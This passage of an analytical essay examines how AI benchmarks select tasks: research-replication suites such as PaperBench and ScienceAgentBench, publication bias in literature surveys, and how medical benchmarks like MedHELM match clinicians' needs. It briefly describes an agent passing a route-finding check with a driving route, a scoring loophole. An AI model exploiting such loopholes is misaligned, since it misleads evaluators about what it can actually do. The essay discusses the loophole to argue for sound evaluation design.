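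The need for annotators narrowed the list further. Starace and colleagues wanted one of each paper's original authors to help write its grading scheme, so they dropped papers if at least three quarters of the authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial laboratories or certain countries. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed. The resulting papers cover 12 of the conference's topics, and their grading schemes contain 8,316 requirements. But the papers represent a fairly narrow population: highly rated experiments that fit on one machine, use openly available models, need no new human participants and have authors willing to help.

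Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench to measure AI autonomy for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which cover AI's ability to do AI research. Those companies train large models across many machines and study models that outsiders can't download. PaperBench excludes both kinds of work, so an agent's score is weak evidence of its ability to do them unless there is evidence that the same skills carry over.

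*ResearchGym* gives an agent a paper's datasets, evaluation code and baseline methods, but not the paper's new method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baselines. The designers started with 1,387 papers that four conferences had singled out in 2025. A language model extracted facts about each paper, such as whether the code was public, whether the evaluation was objective and how much memory the experiments needed. Filters based on these facts left 90 papers. The designers checked these by hand and kept five, about 0.4% of the original pool.

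One of the four conferences was CVPR, a computer vision conference, but none of the five tasks came from it. The designers give six examples of late rejections, and three of them were CVPR papers. One used datasets of more than 300 gigabytes that researchers had to apply for, and another needed more than the available 12 to 24 hours to train and evaluate. The third reported results such as delay and memory use on a particular small device, so running it on other hardware would have made the comparison with the baselines meaningless. The designers also rejected some papers that improved on earlier methods by only a point or two, because this left too little room to tell a good idea from a mediocre one. That is sensible for a test, although researchers in a mature field may have no larger improvement to aim for.

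The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, but these aren't 39 independent research problems, because a sub-task is usually the same problem on another dataset or in another setting. *ResearchGym* draws on recent, highly rated machine-learning research with public code, a numerical measure of success, a clear improvement to aim for and experiments that finish within a day on one graphics processor. With only five papers, it is better read as case studies than as a sample of that research. The designers defend the small number as a choice of depth over breadth and point out that similar benchmarks have two to seven tasks.

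ScienceAgentBench extends beyond machine learning to bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Its designers collected 110 tasks and released 102. They dropped four because the programs ran for too long or were difficult to set up, one because the same program gave different results each time, and three because the experts had judged them unrepresentative. Practical problems therefore removed more tasks than doubts about realism did. Every task also had to begin with a reasonably documented, self-contained piece of published code, which excluded many studies that aren't counted in these eight rejections.

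Chen and colleagues also required every answer to be a Python program, because software can verify a program's output and a scientist can use the program directly. The reference programs average 58.6 lines. This format is realistic for the intended users, scientists who could write such code themselves but want to save time. The benchmark therefore represents one part of scientific work, the processing, modelling and plotting of existing data, in studies with open code. It leaves out earlier steps, such as a chemist's decisions about which compounds to test and the laboratory work that follows.

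### Collecting tasks without papers

Few professional workflows are public, but designers can also ask the people who do the work for tasks. Yuan and colleagues tried this, along with three other methods. They interviewed practitioners, starting from public job descriptions and operations suggested by a language model. The interviews produced good candidates but were too expensive to scale up. Questionnaires were cheap to send out, but respondents struggled to judge how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details afterwards, so few of their suggestions were kept. A language model could propose tasks quickly, but these often had unrealistic files, combined unrelated steps or did not allow for other valid solutions.

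About 90% of the tasks came from the team's brainstorming and annotation. A small group of trained annotators learned about each field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading official documentation and trying out the software. They then drafted tasks based on Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own work experience, and a second annotator reviewed each draft. Two people later completed each task to check that it was solvable and scored fairly.

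The resulting tasks are far more demanding than those in earlier tests of this kind. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the first version of OSWorld. One task is recognisable office work: the agent has to complete an expense claim by reading a policy document, collecting receipts from emails and bank records, and responding to a message that arrives while it is working. But Yuan and colleagues say that public materials lean towards introductory tutorials and isolated difficulties, and those materials were among the annotators' main sources. An annotator can make a tutorial exercise longer and more realistic without knowing which problems accountants spend their time on.

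The team also estimated the tasks' economic coverage from the wages paid in related occupations. Document preparation had the largest share, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8%. These shares show which areas of the economy the tasks touch, but not whether the tasks are typical or important within those areas. Research, education and creative production together account for more than 40% of the benchmark, which may partly reflect what the annotators knew from their own work. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some occupations are underrepresented because some kinds of work are harder to recreate, host and evaluate reliably.

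### When the filters are justified

Designers can defend these filters by arguing that a task measures nothing if nobody can score it reliably. Suppose an agent has to find the shortest walking route, but the scoring program checks only which places the route passes through. Yuan and colleagues point out that the agent could then pass with a driving route. Careful human grading would catch this, but it is slow. In PaperBench, experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. An automated grader that agreed with them fairly well (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect) made it practical to evaluate many systems.

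According to test theory, if a share $r$ of the variation in scores reflects real differences between systems and the rest is random noise, the correlation between the scores and any measure of real work can be at most $\sqrt{r}$. When half the variation is noise, the correlation can't exceed about 0.71, however realistic the task. This is only an upper limit, so even a perfectly repeatable score may be unrelated to real work.

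*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this from DiscoveryBench, where models derive hypotheses from data and are scored on how well these match a reference. Llama-3 scored 12.1 when it could analyse the data and 11.5 when it couldn't see the data. Most of its score evidently came from what it could infer from the question and the dataset description.

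The defence holds best when a task is unscorable for everyone. Few people would object to Chen and colleagues dropping the task whose own reference program gave inconsistent results, since a human scientist's answer would have been just as hard to mark. It also holds when the excluded tasks are no harder or easier for AI systems than the ones that remain. Let $p$ be the share of candidate tasks that pass the filters, $a$ a system's success rate on those tasks and $b$ its success rate on the others. The success rate over all candidates is $pa + (1-p)b$, but the benchmark reports only $a$, which differs from it by

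$$a - \big(pa + (1-p)b\big) = (1-p)(a-b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the filters don't distort the overall score, even if they remove nearly every task. But suppose a quarter of the tasks pass, and a system succeeds on 80% of these and would succeed on 40% of the rest. Its true success rate is then 50%, and the benchmark overstates it by 30 percentage points. Adding more tasks of the kind that passed would give a more precise estimate of the 80% but no information about the 40%.

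Some evidence suggests that the difference can be large, at least for task length. In tests from June 2026, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Newer models would probably do better on both. Still, a designer who had left out the long tasks to save money would have made these models look considerably more capable than they were.

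Easy scoring can also change which ability a benchmark measures. For SciCode, another benchmark that Zhang and colleagues discuss, experts divided scientific programming problems into smaller parts, each with its own automatic tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 26.0% of the parts but only 4.6% of the whole problems. The separate scores show where a model fails, but even the score for whole problems measures how well it carries out an expert's plan. It doesn't measure the ability to work out how to break down a problem, which a scientist needs when there is no plan yet.

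Zhang and colleagues rank benchmarks of automated research by the strength of the claims their designs can support. The five levels, from lowest to highest, are a plausible appearance, correct results under specified checks, evidence about the process, evidence about people's judgements or practical benefit, and a real contribution to science. Most of the benchmarks they classified are at the second level. A good score on ScienceAgentBench, for example, can support the claim that an agent writes working code for a clearly specified step in an analysis. To show that the agent helps chemists finish their studies sooner, researchers would have to observe chemists using it.

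## What can a literature survey show about practitioners' needs?

Suppose that a designer finds 40 papers in which researchers used language models to review contracts, and therefore puts contract review on a task list. Readers might take its presence there as evidence for any of these claims:

- Someone has used AI to review contracts.
- Lawyers commonly use AI for it.
- Help with contract review matters to lawyers.
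- The version in the benchmark matches the reviewing that lawyers do.
- A system that scores well on the benchmark would also do well in a law firm.

Each paper records an attempt to use AI for the task, so the papers are good evidence that someone has tried it, but weak evidence that the use is common or that the test is realistic. Even a large number of papers can't show whether the task matters to lawyers or whether an AI that scores well on the test would also perform well in a law firm.

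### What the papers can support

A count of papers on a task measures how much researchers have worked on it. To find out how common AI use is in practice, one would need to know how often practitioners do the task and how often they use AI for it. Surveys of applications seldom have either figure. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) notes that reviews of AI in software engineering usually cover only papers that already use AI, so they can't even show whether AI research has added to other research or replaced it. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of legal applications, lists the lack of data on user adoption among its limitations. The companies that run the models could supply some of these figures, but according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the use of their flagship models after release is among the subjects they disclose least about.

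A survey's results also depend on which venues it covers. Williams and Kyrkos (2026), in *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, compared the research track of a conference with its track for software engineering in practice. In the practice track, 40.5% of the papers that used language models relied only on commercial ones, compared with 21.2% in the research track. A benchmark designer who surveyed only the research track would get a misleading idea of which models companies use, and perhaps of what they use them for.

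Finding out whether a task matters to practitioners requires asking them. In *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Requirements Engineering Research?* (2020), practitioners rated 435 papers on requirements engineering, the work of deciding what software should do, and in most cases considered the research essential or worthwhile. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (2022) describes an earlier survey in which 512 Microsoft practitioners rated 571 papers. They called some of the ideas "unwise" for reasons including that nobody needed the tool, that it would cost more than it was worth, and that there were more important problems to solve. A benchmark designer would be unlikely to learn any of this from the papers themselves. However, ratings of existing papers can't reveal a need that no paper addresses.

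Some published tasks are questionable even if a system can do them. Paullada and colleagues describe a 2020 competition in which systems had to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades, using only short texts the students had written. A survey would count this as an application, but such texts probably don't contain enough information to rank students this way, and probably no one should use them to do so.

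A good application paper describes the setting in which people do the work, so it gives some evidence about whether a test is realistic. But researchers often simplify the problem or measure the wrong thing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion*, studied tools that suggest the rest of what a programmer is typing. They interviewed 15 programmers, surveyed 599 practitioners from 18 companies, and compared the answers with 26 papers published in leading venues between 2012 and 2022. Ten of the papers dealt with completing whole statements, and most of these scored a suggestion by how closely its text matched what a human had written. Measures of this kind had the least support of any in the survey. More than 80% of respondents wanted the code to be readable and grammatically correct, but none of the papers measured either.

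*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Academic work concentrates on code-level tasks whose results software can check, whereas companies also have to move old systems to new platforms, comply with regulations and coordinate their teams. Small public benchmarks can't fully represent a company's private conventions and codebase of a million lines.

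Finding out whether success on a test means success in practice requires studying what happens after people start using a system. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, cite a review of 62 published studies on machine learning for COVID-19 that found none with potential for clinical use. For software, *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* recommends comparing teams or periods with and without AI, and tracking generated code after programmers accept it, including code they later remove. A survey of papers cannot replace such a study, though it might find one that somebody has already done.

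### How a common task can almost disappear

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how a task list can drift away from demand. Let $b(t)$ be the share of the benchmark that consists of task $t$. Then

$$b(t) \propto p(t) \times s(t) \times f(t),$$

where $p(t)$ is the task's share of real demand, $s(t)$ is its relative chance of reaching the literature, and $f(t)$ is its relative chance of then surviving the feasibility filters, such as the need for shareable data and automatic scoring. Imagine a profession with three tasks:

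| Task | Share of demand ($p$) | Chance of reaching the literature ($s$) | Chance of surviving the filters ($f$) | Share of the literature | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | 60% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 19% | 6% |
| Literature questions | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| Image reading | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 32% | 38% |

For record-keeping, $p \times s$ is 0.06. The total for all three tasks is 0.31, so record-keeping makes up about 19% of the literature. Multiplying by $f$ as well gives 0.012 out of 0.212, or about 6% of the benchmark. Record-keeping fell from 60% of demand to 6% of the benchmark, although nobody in this example decided that it was unimportant.

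A designer who knows only the literature can't infer demand from it, because the same shares of 19%, 48% and 32% would appear if those were the true shares of demand and every task had the same chance of publication. Real surveys have the same problem. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites a review by Hou and colleagues in which 56.65% of the uses of language models in software engineering concerned implementation, 3.9% requirements and 0.92% design. The 2025 paper suggests several possible reasons for such gaps, including researchers' attention, industry's priorities, and the difficulty of automating and evaluating design work. These correspond roughly to $s$, $p$ and $f$ in the model, and the percentages alone can't show how much each contributes.

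A designer with outside data about demand, such as records of how people spend their time, could reweight the scores. Suppose a system scores 50% on record-keeping and 90% on the other two tasks. Its overall benchmark score is about 88%, but it falls to 66% if each task is weighted in proportion to demand. The reweighted score is less precise. If the benchmark has 100 items, about six concern record-keeping, and each of those would now count for ten percentage points. Those six may also be unusually simple examples of record-keeping, since they are the ones that passed the filters.

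Reweighting can't help when $s$ is zero, because the benchmark then has no items to reweight. Wang and colleagues found what looks like such a case. In their survey, 86% of respondents expected a tool to complete file paths, but none of the 26 papers dealt with this. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the methods of the time struggled with names outside their fixed vocabulary. Or researchers may have considered the problem solved, since more than 70% of respondents already used completion for paths. That second explanation is less convincing for predicting the skeleton of a class or method, meaning its outline without the details. No papers dealt with this either, although it was the most wanted kind of statement completion and only 36% of respondents used a tool for it.

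The value of $p$ depends on how demand is measured. If it is measured in hours, most of the demand in the example is for record-keeping. But if demand is weighted by stakes, and an hour of image reading has ten times the stakes of an hour spent on either of the other tasks, image reading would account for 53% of demand and record-keeping for 32%. The benchmark's 38% for image reading would then be too low rather than too high. Measuring demand by how often people do each task, or by how much money depends on it, could give another ranking.

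Demand for a kind of work also differs from demand for AI to do it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks in their jobs. The ten occupations with the strongest average desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25. Some of these occupations may be small, but the figure suggests that current use can differ greatly from what workers want. A designer therefore has to choose a definition of demand before claiming that a benchmark represents it.

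### Why tasks differ in their chance of publication

The best evidence that $s$ varies concerns failures. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. Engineers already have good numerical methods for these equations, so machine learning is useful mainly if it is faster. Of 82 articles that compared the two, 76 reported that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. But 60 of the 76 made an unfair comparison, for instance with a slow numerical method or with one set to be much more accurate than necessary. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger numerical method, which beat machine learning in seven.

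McGreivy and Hakim also examined articles that used the physics-informed neural network, a popular technique that specialists already know is slower than conventional methods at this job. They took a random sample of 60 and checked whether the abstracts mentioned speed or computational cost relative to conventional methods. Only 8% did, compared with 80% of abstracts from the 76 articles that claimed an advantage. Researchers evidently report speed when the result is good and tend to leave it out when it isn't. McGreivy and Hakim describe this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof, and their review covers only one area of physics.

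In a Registered Report, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites work by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of standard psychology papers but 44% of Registered Reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

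The effect on a task list is partly conjecture, because these studies counted missing results rather than missing tasks. But if researchers shelve projects in which AI failed, the tasks that AI does badly will have a lower $s$, and a benchmark based on the literature will make AI systems look more capable than they are. The example of the fluid equations also shows that a task can have dozens of papers even though practitioners already have a better tool for it.

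There is also fairly direct evidence that researchers choose applications because a dataset exists. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared research on lung cancer and breast cancer. Datasets of lung images were widely available on competition websites, but they knew of only one competition for mammograms. Among AI papers, the share about lung imaging rose markedly in 2016, around the time of several lung competitions on Kaggle. In general medical oncology, the shares about lung and breast cancer stayed fairly constant. Varoquaux and Cheplygina only suspect that the competitions caused the rise, but the comparison with oncology makes it less likely that lung cancer had suddenly become more important to doctors. A public dataset also helps a task pass the feasibility filters later, so the same task can benefit at both stages.

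Confidential work is harder to measure. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) examined a sample of AI preprints and found that 23.2% of the academic ones later reached full publication, compared with 4.7% of the industrial ones. A designer who searches only journals and conference proceedings would therefore miss much of the industrial work, though a search of preprints could still find it.

Other work never becomes a paper. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report, describes a study of 317 AI start-ups that had each been valued at over a billion dollars. More than half had never played a leading role in a paper or preprint, though the study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many of these companies prefer. For companies that use AI rather than build it, the evidence is mostly testimony. *Topological Data Analysis in smart manufacturing* (2023), a survey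 of how factories apply a family of methods for finding shapes in data, concludes from its authors' experience that companies sometimes publish such applications only after a long delay, if at all, because secrecy gives them an advantage. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) similarly states that software companies are often unwilling or unable to let researchers publish internal data, or even findings based on them. Practitioners write a great deal outside journals, but researchers quoted in *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021) complain that academic reviews leave it out.

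Researchers may also prefer problems from their own work. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match preprints on AI agents with occupational tasks. The three tasks with the most papers, over 1,100 each, all belonged to computer scientists and programmers. However, the top task, to "apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology", describes almost any paper on AI, which weakens this evidence. Other studies suggest that researchers aren't typical users. In a survey of about 60 people described in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), academics used language models mainly for writing, and people in industry mainly for programming. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that workers preferred straightforward AI systems, while developers intended to build polite ones. *Bias in medical AI* reports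 that in one study, most authors of clinical AI papers were data experts rather than clinicians, and over 40% of the papers were about radiology.

Publication delay lowers $s$ for tasks that have only recently become possible. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. At publication, the newest model in each had been out for a median of 474 days. In 2026, a successor was already available for 97% of the publications where Gabashvili could identify one. Faster peer review would help only a little, because for 80.6% of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

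Gabashvili measured the age of models rather than tasks, and a task may stay relevant for much longer. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cautions that the age of a model doesn't by itself make a study obsolete. Doctors who wanted help with a task in 2023 may well still want it, even though the model in the study is long out of date. The greater risk is that a designer leaves out a task because of an old paper's conclusion that AI couldn't do it. Abstracts make this mistake easy. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras (2026) estimated that 52.5% of audited abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

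The role of novelty is the least certain. McGreivy and Hakim say that machine-learning research rewards new ideas as well as positive results, and repeated papers on the same routine task, such as filling in a form, would presumably be hard to publish. This would explain why routine work is rare in the literature. But routine work also tends to involve confidential data, and none of these studies separated the two effects.

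### Do capability tests escape the problem?

Designers who only want to test a general capability don't need a survey of applications, because any task that requires the capability will do, whether or not it resembles anyone's work. Designers who point out that their tasks come from real applications are usually suggesting that the scores are evidence of performance in those applications, so they can't dismiss the survey's limits by saying that they are testing general capability.

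Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the evidence needed before a capability score can be used as a measure of performance at work. For example, someone who wants to choose a language model for filling in tax forms by its reasoning score should first check that the score correlates strongly with skill at that task. Psychologists call such a correlation criterion validity.

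Such correlations may be easy to find without meaning much. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models. A standard statistical method for finding the capabilities behind test scores produced one dominant factor, which seemed to be mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models did better at most things, so scores on nearly any two tests would correlate to some extent. This gives the objection some support, because even an unrealistic test could help a company rank a small model below a large one. The test would be less useful for choosing between models of similar size, and it wouldn't show whether the best model was good enough, since a model can come first on every test and still make too many mistakes on tax forms.

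### Can practitioners name needs for tools they haven't seen?

A different objection is that asking practitioners won't help, because they can't imagine what future systems will do. Wang and colleagues' survey gives this some support. The kinds of code completion that respondents wanted most were much the same as those they already used, and only about 13% had tried newer tools such as GitHub Copilot. Few would have thought to ask for an AI agent that writes a whole program. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not fully know what AI can do, and that some may hide their real views because they fear for their jobs.

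But researchers' imaginations are limited too, often by the methods they know. In Wang and colleagues' study, the practitioners were the ones who mentioned file paths and skeletons. And people don't need to understand AI to describe what they do all day, which parts take the longest and where mistakes have serious consequences. A benchmark designer can ask them about the work and ask AI specialists what is feasible. Shao and colleagues did roughly this, and had 52 AI experts rate how well current systems could do each task. The correlation between the experts' ratings and the workers' desire for automation was only 0.17. It would have been much higher if workers had simply asked for whatever AI could already do.

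The wording of the questions matters, however. For *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), researchers collected examples of developers using ChatGPT for software design, then surveyed practitioners about the same subject. They took some of the survey's answer options from those examples, so they warn that the survey can't independently confirm their earlier findings. A benchmark designer who asks practitioners to rate a list of tasks from the literature has the same problem. The practitioners can say which of the listed tasks are useless, but they will bring up missing tasks only if the designer also lets them describe their work in their own words.

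## How well do medical benchmarks match clinicians' work?

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have surveyed the benchmarks, the published evaluations and the wishes of practitioners. The surveys used different methods and covered different years, but together they show which kinds of work lacked tests and suggest some reasons.

### The benchmarks available in 2020

Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals*, knew of no earlier study comparing medical benchmarks with the needs of health care. In November 2020, they searched a large preprint server and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They added datasets from competition websites, bringing their catalogue to 450 language datasets. They counted 205 of these as benchmarks because those datasets had clear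 evaluation criteria and were available to other researchers.

Two physicians then judged how relevant each dataset was to clinical work. A directly relevant benchmark tests something clinicians do, such as finding literature that helps with a diagnosis. An indirectly relevant one tests a technical step that might help, such as extracting information from clinical documents. HELM makes a similar distinction between user-facing tasks and intermediate steps. Of the 135 clinically relevant benchmarks, 18 were directly relevant and 117 were indirectly relevant.

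Seven of the 18 involved finding documents or answering questions from text. The other 11 involved answering questions about medical images, writing reports on them or labelling them. That is a lot of image tasks for a catalogue of language datasets, and Blagec and colleagues had left out ordinary image classification, so the full set of medical benchmarks was probably even more weighted towards images.

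### What clinicians wanted to hand over

To compare these benchmarks with clinicians' wishes, Blagec and colleagues used a survey from *Towards better healthcare* (Fruehwirt and Duckworth, 2021). According to the study's preprint (Frühwirt and Duckworth, 2019; the spelling of the name varies), the researchers recruited 150 practitioners from various health professions and showed them the work activities that O*NET lists for their occupation. The practitioners rated how desirable it would be to automate each activity completely, from 1 (very undesirable) to 4 (very desirable), and gave 2,278 ratings in all.

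Frühwirt and Duckworth combined the ratings for each activity, taking into account how much each person tended to agree with the others. They then trained a statistical model to predict an activity's desirability from 120 features describing the skills, knowledge and abilities that O*NET lists for the occupations involved. The model produced scores for 191 activities, with a mean of 2.83.

Writing reports or evaluations scored 3.71, second only to maintaining medical equipment. Diagnosing medical conditions scored 2.87 and prescribing medications 2.73, both close to the mean. Operating on patients scored 2.12, and counselling clients on mental health or personal achievement 1.65.

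Blagec and colleagues selected the activities that physicians commonly perform and that language technology could help with. They matched a benchmark to an activity if its task was directly relevant. Of the 15 most wanted activities, 11 had no directly relevant benchmark. Ten of these had no benchmark at all, and the other, medical billing, had three indirectly relevant ones. There were three directly relevant benchmarks for writing reports, four for reviewing professional literature, and one for gathering information from patient histories.

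The remaining activity, processing x-rays and other medical images, was only fifteenth on the list. But it had nine direct and 24 indirect benchmarks, more than the other 14 activities combined.

Blagec and colleagues emphasise the lack of benchmarks for documentation and administration, and six of the seven administrative activities in the top 15 had no direct benchmark. But neither did four of the seven activities they classified as clinical care, including developing treatment plans and verifying the accuracy of patient information. The one scientific activity, preparing reports or presentations, also had no direct benchmark.

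### Possible reasons for the gap

Blagec and colleagues' main explanation is patient privacy. They counted only datasets that other researchers could obtain, but much clinical AI research uses a single institution's records, which take work and money to share safely. Researchers may therefore have studied a task that has no benchmark. Blagec and colleagues also suggest that researchers prioritize work that directly affects treatment, such as diagnosis, even though paperwork takes up much of clinicians' time. They add that good clinical benchmarks are expensive to create and that researchers have little incentive to do so.

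Each explanation accounts for part of the pattern. Privacy could explain why nobody had published a test of checking patient information, but it is less convincing for ordering medical supplies, which needn't involve patients' records. A preference for work that affects treatment could explain the neglect of supplies, but not of treatment plans. X-rays are patient data too, so privacy can't be an absolute barrier. Public x-ray datasets already existed, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina's comparison of lung and breast cancer suggested that researchers tend to work where there are data.

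### How far to trust the comparison

The order within the top 15 activities means little, because the model's uncertainty for most scores is about 0.4 points. The ratings also came from many health professions, although Blagec and colleagues selected the activities of physicians. This may have affected the third-ranked activity, "Develop treatment plans for patients or clients", which scored 3.58 in the preprint. The similarly worded "Develop medical treatment plans" scored 2.77, which is below the average for all activities. The difference probably arises because O*NET links the two to different occupations, and the word "clients" suggests therapists and social workers more than physicians.

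Practitioners rated complete automation, but a doctor might welcome a second opinion on a diagnosis without wanting a machine to make it. The ranking therefore probably understates the demand for AI that assists with clinical judgement, which is the demand that would justify most diagnostic benchmarks. It would be less misleading for data entry, which few people would want to keep doing themselves. Frühwirt and Duckworth also acknowledge that patients may have different preferences from practitioners.

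Matching benchmarks to activities also has limits. The matching was generous in some ways, since a set of questions such as "Is there evidence of an aortic aneurysm?" could count as covering the processing of x-rays. The three benchmarks for writing reports appear to be the three for radiology and pathology reports, which are of little use to a physician who wants help with a referral letter. In an informal check, Blagec and colleagues also found items that no clinician would need answered, such as "What is not pictured in this image?" However, the matching left out any private tests that hospitals or companies were using, because datasets had to be obtainable.

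These problems make the exact count of 11 out of 15 uncertain. They don't cast much doubt on the broader finding, because the most-wanted administrative activities had almost no benchmarks under either definition of relevance, strict or loose.

### What researchers tested once chatbots arrived

The catalogue predates ChatGPT, and researchers have since tested language models on medicine in large numbers. Bedi, Liu and colleagues reviewed 519 such studies in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, which the medical journal *JAMA* published online in October 2024. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care, as *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports in a summary of the review. Billing codes and prescriptions each accounted for 0.2%, which means about one study each. (*Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives 0.2% as the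 share for administrative tasks as a whole, so readers may come across both versions.)

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, found that medical licensing exams and diagnosis together accounted for about 64% of the evaluations. Exams avoid confidential data, difficult scoring and the need for scarce annotators, which probably explains both their popularity and much of the 5% figure.

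Blagec and colleagues counted datasets and the *JAMA* review counted studies, so their results could have been quite different, but both found little on administration. However, the availability of public data and ease of scoring influence both which datasets researchers build and which studies they run, so the agreement is better evidence of what researchers do than of what clinicians need.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes an evaluation of general-purpose models on 2,400 real patient cases. The models could not reliably order suitable diagnostic tests or follow instructions for long, and their answers changed with the wording of the prompt. These models, which included Llama 2, are now old and their scores don't matter much. But ordering the next test is part of a doctor's job, and exam questions usually leave it out by supplying the relevant results.

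### MedHELM's first list and its 29 clinicians

Bedi, Cui and colleagues built MedHELM to fill these gaps. It applies HELM's approach to medicine; HELM is the general benchmark that took its tasks from conference tracks. The preprint appeared in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, online in January 2026.

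They started with the tasks that the *JAMA* review had found in researchers' evaluations. With one clinician, they reorganised these into 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories: clinical decision support, clinical documentation, patient communication and education, medical research assistance, and administration and workflow. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), an earlier account by the same team, instead describes the starting point as tasks that practitioners "deem worthwhile". It mentions that clinicians and administrators helped to gather uses for language models, but the later article traces the 98 tasks to the review. A task that nobody had evaluated was therefore unlikely to be on that first list unless the reviewers or the clinician thought to add it.

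Bedi, Cui and colleagues then asked 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties to check the list in a survey that took about half an hour. The survey produced two figures that are easy to misread.

For the first part, each clinician assigned each of the 21 subcategories to one of the five categories. They chose the intended category 96.7% of the time, which is all but about 20 of 609 decisions if everyone completed the exercise. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so this is good evidence that the names are clear and the categories don't overlap much. Bedi, Cui and colleagues say it also suggests that the taxonomy captures how health professionals think about their work. But the clinicians didn't create the categories, and some of the labels make the answer obvious. For example, "Documenting patient visits" clearly belongs under "Clinical documentation", as the first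 draft called that category. Sorting the subcategories correctly also doesn't show that clinicians actually perform these tasks.

The second part asked how comprehensive the list was, from 1 if it covered very few routine medical tasks to 5 if it covered all of them. The mean was 4.21, with a standard deviation of 0.675. The standard error is therefore

$$\frac{0.675}{\sqrt{29}} \approx 0.125,$$

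and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.95 to 4.47. This is better evidence of content validity than the sorting exercise, because it concerns what the list contains. It is still an overall impression, though, and a rating of 4 doesn't mean that the list covered four fifths of clinicians' work.

The clinicians' completeness rating of 4.21 needs care because it applies to an earlier list of 98 tasks. After the clinicians wrote 107 comments, the team clarified definitions, added a subcategory and expanded the list to 121 tasks. Almost a fifth of the final tasks were therefore added after the clinicians had rated the list as fairly complete. The longer list is presumably more complete, but the clinicians may also have overlooked some tasks, since people who read a long list of sensible tasks tend to think of variations on them.

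Neither part covered how often a task comes up, how long it takes, or how much a clinician would like help with it, so MedHELM's list shows only that a task is part of medical work. "Generate visit progress notes" and "Generate genomic analysis reports" each count as one task, although the first must be far more common. Frühwirt and Duckworth at least asked about desirability in their survey, and O*NET has frequency ratings.

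Of the 29 clinicians who answered the survey, 26 were from Stanford University. Nine practised internal medicine, while emergency medicine, psychiatry and paediatrics had one each. Stanford HAI credits 25 people as survey contributors, and nearly all of them are also co-authors of the *Nature Medicine* article. Many respondents therefore probably had a stake in the project, and may have been less willing than strangers to call the list irrelevant. This is not unusual, as the experts who checked ScienceAgentBench were also co-authors.

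The survey sample fits the administrative tasks least well. MedHELM assigns these tasks to administrators, office staff and billing specialists, but the survey included only clinicians. A surgeon knows that someone schedules the operating theatre, but may not know which part of that job takes the most time.

### From 121 tasks to 37 benchmarks

The 2026 version of MedHELM has 37 benchmarks, with at least one in each of the 22 subcategories, which Bedi, Cui and colleagues call full coverage. Coverage of the 121 individual tasks is much lower. If each benchmark tested one task, the suite would cover at most 37 tasks, or 31%. The true figure could be somewhat higher because a few benchmarks mix several tasks, or lower if several benchmarks test the same one.

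The benchmarks are also spread unevenly across subcategories. Fifteen have just one, as Bedi, Cui and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations, and the other seven share the remaining 22. Clinical decision support has 12 benchmarks, and administration has five. A model's average score weights every benchmark equally, so decision support makes up 32% of it and administration 14%. These shares depend on how many datasets the team found or made rather than on how clinicians spend their time.

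Even so, MedHELM tests much of what was missing in 2020. The table lists the 11 wanted activities that had no direct benchmark in Blagec and colleagues' catalogue, each with the closest MedHELM benchmark, judging by the descriptions in the 2025 preprint. The matches are rough and fairly generous.

| Wanted activity with no direct benchmark in 2020 | Closest benchmark in MedHELM |
|---|---|
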